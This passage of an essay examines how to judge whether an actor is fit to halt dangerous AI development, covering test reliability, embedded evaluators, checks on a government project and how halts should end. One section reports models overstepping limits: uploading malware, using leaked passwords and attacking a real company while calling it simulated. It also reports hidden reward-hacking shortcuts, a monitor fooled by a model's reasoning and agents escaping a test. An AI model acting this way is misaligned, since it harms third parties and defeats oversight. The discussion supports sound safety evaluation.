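Four such tests would raise the probability that the actor is fit to 99%. But if the second test has the same blind spot as the first, every unfit actor that passed the first will also pass the second, and the probability stays at 76%. For example, if two panels of assessors both rely on interviews with the actor's staff, and the staff have agreed to lie, the second panel will learn nothing new. Many pairs of tests would share only some of their blind spots. If an unfit actor that had passed the first test had a 60% chance of passing the second, an actor that passed both would be 83% likely to be fit.

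Failing a test is more informative than passing one. An actor that fails the first test is only about 7% likely to be fit, so developers should pay particular attention to a halting actor that publishes its successes but not the number of tests it took.

How much a pass shows also depends on how many of the actors that might claim this role are fit for it. If only one in ten is, a single pass raises the chance that an actor is fit to 26%, and two independent passes raise it to only 53%. Developers also need the actor to have good judgement, ability and restraint. If separate tests made them 91% confident of each, and the three were independent, the chance that the actor had all three would be about 75%, which might still be enough for a short pause.

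These calculations assume that someone knows how often unfit actors pass the assessment. Medical researchers can try a new test on people already known to be healthy or ill, but nobody has a group of halting actors known to be unfit. A partial substitute would be to hire a team to play a badly motivated actor and see how often the assessors caught it. The figure would be rough, since real deceivers might be more skilled and would have more at stake.

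### Assessing an AI system that the actor relies on

An actor that halts dangerous AI development might use AI to judge evidence of danger, look for hidden chips or carry out the halt. The people under its authority would need to know whether that AI was reliable. As of late 2026, available tests still miss serious faults.

In the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install their programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

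In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers reran it from various points in the record and edited what it had seen. When they made it more obvious that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it finish the job. An AI whose job was to halt dangerous projects might similarly discount signs that a project was harmless.

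Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, understood it was attacking a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. A halting AI could shut down the wrong data centre for a similar reason. Encouragingly, the model was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, though it has since added one. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated runs, far less often than Mythos 5. They did so only after saying, correctly, that the situation was fake, so the result doesn't show what they would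 do if they knew it was real. Anyone testing a halting AI would face the same difficulty, because the only safe way to test a worldwide halt is to simulate it, and a capable system may notice the simulation.

Anthropic also tested whether a second AI that reviews records of the models' work would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had largely repeated the model's error, so its approval would have added almost no evidence of safety beyond the model's own assurance.

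Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An assessor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved a great deal. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

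A developer can accidentally score a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during training and not notice for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases at Anthropic. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the system that scored the model during training, and it affected three models before the company noticed. An assessor therefore needs to know how a developer trained a model before deciding how much weight to give its reasoning as evidence.

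Some results are better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Passing such tests makes a serious fault less likely. But Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 extensively before releasing it, so passing today's tests is not strong enough evidence to let an AI decide on a halt. A halting actor would have a better case if it used AI for work that people can check, such as identifying buildings with suspicious power consumption for inspectors to visit.

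### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside assessors often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while a company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that testing finished models could not have caught this incident.

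Two developers began admitting assessors in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

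Having an assessor work inside the company is an advance on earlier reviews. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its nonpublic evidence came from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. An assessor in that position mostly sees what the company chooses to provide. Someone who works in the building can also notice problems that nobody thought to mention.

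The public may still see little of what the assessors find. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

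Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. That may be reasonable, since people trust auditors in the same way. But if a halting actor cited the assessment to a rival, the rival would also need grounds for trusting METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

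These are good reasons not to rely on METR alone, but they do not make its findings worthless. Friendly assessors can still report unwelcome facts, and if Anthropic ended their access, other developers would learn something from that too. Anthropic also found its fourth security incident, which its own search had missed, while assembling records for METR's outside review.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect such plans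 in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. Under its terms, Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers need to know what an assessor was unable to examine to judge what it means when the assessor finds nothing wrong.

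The assessors at both companies mainly study AI models and how the companies develop and control them. A company that planned to halt its rivals would also have to let them examine that plan, including who could order the halt and what would happen to the rivals' customers. A treaty body could go further and admit assessors chosen by the developers it meant to bind. Having different organisations use different methods would help, because two reports from METR, or two assessors who trust the same internal records, may miss the same problems.

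### Checks on a centralised project

The halting actor might also be a government that stops private development while continuing its own. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safety features for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The paper draws partly on interviews with experts and does not endorse such a project. Several of the features would also help outsiders judge whether the government was fit to halt everyone else.

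Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so the leaders have time to react. Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

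Staff who disagreed with a decision could raise their concerns through a formal process that had to resolve them, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Staff or leaders could start an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to present a safety case before continuing, which would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. The people who estimated the risk of a catastrophe would be separate from those responsible for managing it.

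The most important proposal is for Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Private developers could check much of this before a halt by reading the law, finding out who sat on the board and asking whether it had ever refused anything. Three years without a refusal would be hard to interpret, because the project might have been careful or the board might have been weak. A refusal that delayed the project by several months, and that its leaders obeyed, would be much better evidence that the board had real power.

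These checks, like evidence shown only to Congress, would do less to reassure a laboratory in China. A single determined administration might also fill every body in the scheme with loyalists. Hastings-Woodhouse does suggest preparing for internal power grabs and, separately, developing ways to verify international limits on AI. The verification work could reassure foreign developers more, especially if the government offered to let their inspectors try the methods on its project.

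### Evidence about what the organisation wants

No test of a model can show why the organisation that controls it wants a halt, because a perfectly obedient AI would carry out a plan to ruin the organisation's rivals as reliably as a plan to prevent a disaster. Evidence about motives has to come from what the organisation's people have done, particularly when honesty or restraint was against their own interests.

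One source of evidence is the difference between what an organisation says publicly and what it writes privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example that METR found. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had significantly accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference was a small one of emphasis, not a lie, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's warnings would want to know about it.

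Anthropic has also corrected itself in public. In July it described its security incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model said it believed. The correction is only moderately to Anthropic's credit, because the company expected METR to examine the same records and so had reason to correct itself first.

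Promises to be fair provide almost no evidence of good motives, since good and bad actors will both make them. Sacrifices are better evidence. Suppose that 60% of well-motivated companies, but only 5% of badly motivated ones, would let a body chosen partly by their rivals decide when a halt ends. If a company initially seemed 50% likely to be well motivated, agreeing to this would raise that probability to 92%. Declining would lower it to about 30%, and it would be reasonable to ask the company why it declined.

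Because leaders change, developers should put more weight on whether outsiders can remove the actor than on how decent its present leaders seem. They can also check this before a halt, by asking who could dismiss those leaders, who pays the inspectors and who holds the passwords to any AI system involved. If the answer is always the actor itself, its subjects would depend on the goodwill of future leaders who have not yet been chosen.

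## Setting limits, and dealing with mistaken orders

An actor that passes all these tests may order developers to do only what it can help them do well, and only while it can help. If developers have a duty to obey a treaty body because it can stop every frontier laboratory at once, the body may set a training limit and send inspectors to check compliance. It may not tell laboratories what to charge for their existing products, because its ability to stop a race has nothing to do with pricing.

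### When authority lapses

Authority lapses when the danger ends, but it can also lapse while some danger remains. In the earlier two-developer example, halting together was better than racing only if the race carried a risk above about 11.4%. If safety research cut that risk from 25% to 8%, each developer's expected payoff would be 22 from racing and 10 from halting, so the coordination argument would no longer support the order. But an 8% risk would still justify the halt if the developers must give enough weight to strangers.

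A better coordinating body can also end an actor's authority. A company might order its rivals to stop in an emergency because nobody else can. Once a treaty body has inspectors working in every relevant country, the rivals do better by following it instead, even if the company has made no mistakes. A treaty that exists only on paper does not end the company's authority.

Finally, the actor may start giving orders on matters where it is no better a guide than its subjects. A body that is good at judging training runs might start deciding whom laboratories may hire. It is likely to claim this wider power, since governments make similar claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks states claim that their laws displace every reason that applies to their citizens, unless the law itself provides otherwise. Developers need not accept such a claim.

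A developer that wants to resume training will probably be the first to claim that the actor's authority has lapsed. An expiry date or a named reviewer makes it easier for everyone to tell when it really has.

### What a binding order displaces

Raz models pre-emption on arbitration, in which two people agree to accept the decision of an arbitrator who weighs the reasons on both sides. If the loser then weighs the decision against her original reasons, she counts those reasons twice. A halted laboratory would likewise count forty successful safety tests twice if it weighed the order against them after the treaty body had already considered them.

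A directive includes what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on the reasons the directive displaces. In his example, an officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a civilian's van. Jeremy is convinced the arguments favour disobeying, but he believes his position in the army means it is not for him to act on them. Similarly, staff at a laboratory ordered to halt a training run may redo the risk estimate, publish it and campaign for release from the order, but they may not restart the run because of their new estimate.

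Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, rejects this account of exclusion. Someone who has made a decision often has good reason to stop deliberating, because more thought would take time or expose her to temptation. Moore thinks it would take "magical alchemy" to turn this reason not to reconsider into a reason not to be motivated by certain considerations. Arbitration seems to require something else. Double counting happens when people add up reasons to find out what is right, so Moore concludes that the displaced reasons must be left out of the sum altogether.

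If the reasons against a halt dropped out once it was ordered, it would be hard to explain why a halted laboratory should ask for release. Patients who could benefit from a safe system lose something every day it stays off, and that loss is a large part of the case for reviewing the order. Raz can say that the benefit remains a reason to train, although the laboratory isn't allowed to act on it for now. Moore is more convincing about motives, since a treaty body doesn't need to control why a laboratory stays shut. For a halt, pre-emption need only mean that the laboratory doesn't restart on its own judgement of a question the order has settled.

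Other philosophers treat a directive as an especially weighty reason that strong enough evidence could outweigh. But the laboratory would do the weighing, and if billions of dollars depend on its conclusion, it may well overrate its own evidence. The order would then fail to restrain the laboratory that most needed restraint.

### A halted laboratory with new evidence

Suppose a treaty body halts training at a laboratory in March because the laboratory's latest model disabled a monitoring program in 12 of 200 tests. The laboratory finds and fixes the fault, and by July the model has completed 2,000 tests without interfering with the monitor. The laboratory publishes the results and asks to resume training.

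The treaty body could not have considered the July results in March, so the laboratory would not be counting them twice if it acted on them. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz allows the parties to an arbitration to ignore the decision if the arbitrator was drunk or took a bribe, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. This seems to leave the laboratory free to restart.

But an arbitrator usually decides once, whereas a treaty body can remain in place to judge later evidence. The body might have ordered the laboratory to stop until inspectors were satisfied that the fault was gone. That order would also settle who decides whether the new results are good enough, and it would exclude the laboratory's own answer as long as the inspectors would judge better. If the body ordered a stop without providing for new evidence, the case for excluding the July results is much weaker.

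Even an honest laboratory has reason to want someone else to decide. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is still dangerous. The laboratory would convince itself that the model was safe 95% of the time if it was safe, and 30% of the time if it was dangerous. Once the laboratory is convinced, the chance of danger is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 7.3%.

If an independent review that clears 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones also clears this model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.4%. Review matters even more if several laboratories could each release the model on their own, because one laboratory's misjudgment would then be enough to release it (the unilateralist's curse).

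Courts can provide a similar check on arbitration. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Rare Admittance of Nova by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (2009) describes a dispute over a consultancy agreement. After the arbitrator's interim award, one company said it had found evidence that the agreement was really an undertaking to commit bribery. It asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to revise the award, and the court confirmed that it could rule on such requests. The new evidence gave the company grounds to ask a court to reopen the question, but not to decide it alone.

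Safety is also only part of the reason to obey. The laboratory's rivals may have stopped on the understanding that it would stop too. If it restarts, they may restart with less safe models, and the July results would not prevent that. The rivals would need to know that the run was an approved exception and that they could apply for one on the same terms.

A treaty body can't preserve its authority by ignoring the results, because it would then no longer be a better judge of them than the laboratory is. It is difficult to decide how long the body may take to respond. Perez describes an 1898 rule of London's Metropolitan Railway, under which a driver who ran over a warning detonator had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. That is sensible on a railway, but a similar rule would let a treaty body prolong a halt indefinitely by staying silent. A better rule would keep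 the order in force until a fixed deadline, then automatically send the case to a different reviewer.

### Clear mistakes and irreversible ones

It still seems irrational to follow an order that one can see is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd for the view that practical authority is incoherent and that political authorities can only be theoretical ones. On this view, a treaty body's order is at most good evidence of what the laboratory already has reason to do, and a laboratory with better evidence should follow that instead.

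Raz's answer is the exception for clear mistakes, which need not be large. His example is adding up a long list of numbers. If exactly one of them includes a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. But a total that is wrong by thousands may look plausible until someone redoes the whole sum.

An order would be clearly mistaken if it named the wrong data centre or treated a run of 10²³ operations as a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory can recognise these errors without repeating the risk assessment, but it would have to repeat the assessment to recognise that inspectors gave too much weight to one alarming test. Raz could reply to Hurd that in the second case the laboratory only believes the order is wrong, and that laboratories that believe this may often be mistaken.

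Research can sometimes make a mistake clear, as when a laboratory takes four months to find a bug in the inspectors' test software, but anyone can then confirm it in an hour. Evidence that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations is seldom so easy to check.

Even an exception for clear mistakes is dangerous if acting on it could cause irreversible harm. Imagine that a laboratory thinks an order is clearly mistaken, and that a review would take a month. If it restarts now and is wrong, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. On Bostrom's figures, about 5 million people die each month, so killing everyone alive would cost roughly 1,600 times as many lives. Even if this one system could prevent all the deaths in that month, restarting would save more lives on average only if

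p > (1 − p) × 0.10 × 1,600,

where p is the chance that the laboratory is right. It would have to be more than 99.4% sure. Few people can reliably tell 99% confidence from 99.9%, so the laboratory should generally wait for the review. It could still act on an error such as a wrong address once it had confirmed the error with the treaty body.

If the treaty body instead wrongly clears a dangerous run, the laboratory can simply stay stopped.

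Stopping can also kill people. In July 2013, as Perez recounts, a fire broke out on a freight train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters shut down the locomotive as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died. Shutting down the locomotive was an enormous mistake, but the firefighters could hardly have recognised it at a glance.

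An exception for clear mistakes gives little protection in such cases, so the people who write the order must provide that protection by specifying how to shut a system down safely and what must keep running. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a laboratory can see that stopping at once would injure patients, and the treaty body never considered that risk, the order does not settle whether the laboratory must stop at once. The laboratory may take the time it needs to stop safely.

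### Reviewing and ending a halt

Since subjects can seldom correct a mistaken halt by disobeying, how the halt ends matters a good deal. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted has unlimited duration. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, there is a consensus that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They add that leaders may also want solutions to problems such as unemployment first. But a halt that continued only because of unemployment would need a new justification, because a body that judges extinction risk well may not judge labour markets well.

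The draft makes the main halt much harder to end than emergency restrictions. The director-general's emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them, so either the United States or China can end them by refusing approval. The original limits have no expiry date, and either country can block a change to them, so one government could keep the halt going after the other had concluded that the danger was over. The Council must hold a review conference every three years, but the halt continues unless the Council agrees to change it.

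A halted laboratory would have no direct right of appeal. If the technical body pauses a training run, the pause lasts until the body deems the run safe, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. Only states can start the fast dispute procedure, in which a government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. The laboratory would therefore have to persuade its own government to take up the case. The laboratory could also ask for an exemption for safety evaluations, which the technical body may grant even for runs above the normal limit.

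A state could not escape a halt it thought mistaken by withdrawing. It would have to give up its large chip clusters, and it would still face sabotage or attack if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These threats might prevent a catastrophe, but they would not show that the state still had a duty to obey.

The AI rules that Perez surveyed also leave open who may authorise a restart. Perez proposes that emergency orders give reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. Each order would state the conditions for resuming and who can certify that the operator has met them. The proposal concerns AI systems already in use, but it would suit a halt on training too.

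The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give companies a way to challenge a mistaken order. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the government would have to decide within five days. A federal appeals court could then review the decision. In the meantime, the company would have to obey the order even if it concluded that the order was wrong, much as pre-emption requires. However, the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting the system.

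Aviation regulators lift a grounding only after repairs. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had formally established why two of the aircraft had crashed. It set no end date, and each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had made specified corrections. This works when engineers can identify a fault and check the repair. If nobody can say what would make a frontier AI system safe, a halt that requires proof of safety may never end.

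An expiry date avoids that problem but may end a necessary halt by accident. Suppose a halt needs to last two years, and officials wrongly fail to renew it 5% of the time. If each order lasts a month, the halt needs 23 renewals and has a 31% chance of lasting the full two years. If each order lasts a year, it needs one renewal and the chance is 95%. It would make sense to start with a short order, which does less harm if it is mistaken, and allow longer renewals once independent reviewers have examined the evidence.

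Those reviewers also need enough power to enforce their decisions. After the 2010 blowout at the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

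A treaty body could defend a blanket halt on AI training more easily than the department could defend one on drilling, because one laboratory's training run may restart a race, whereas one rig's drilling does not make other rigs less safe. But if the body could reissue any order the reviewer struck down, a laboratory would gain nothing by winning its case. The reviewer should therefore be able to stop the body from issuing a similar order unless it presents new evidence of danger.
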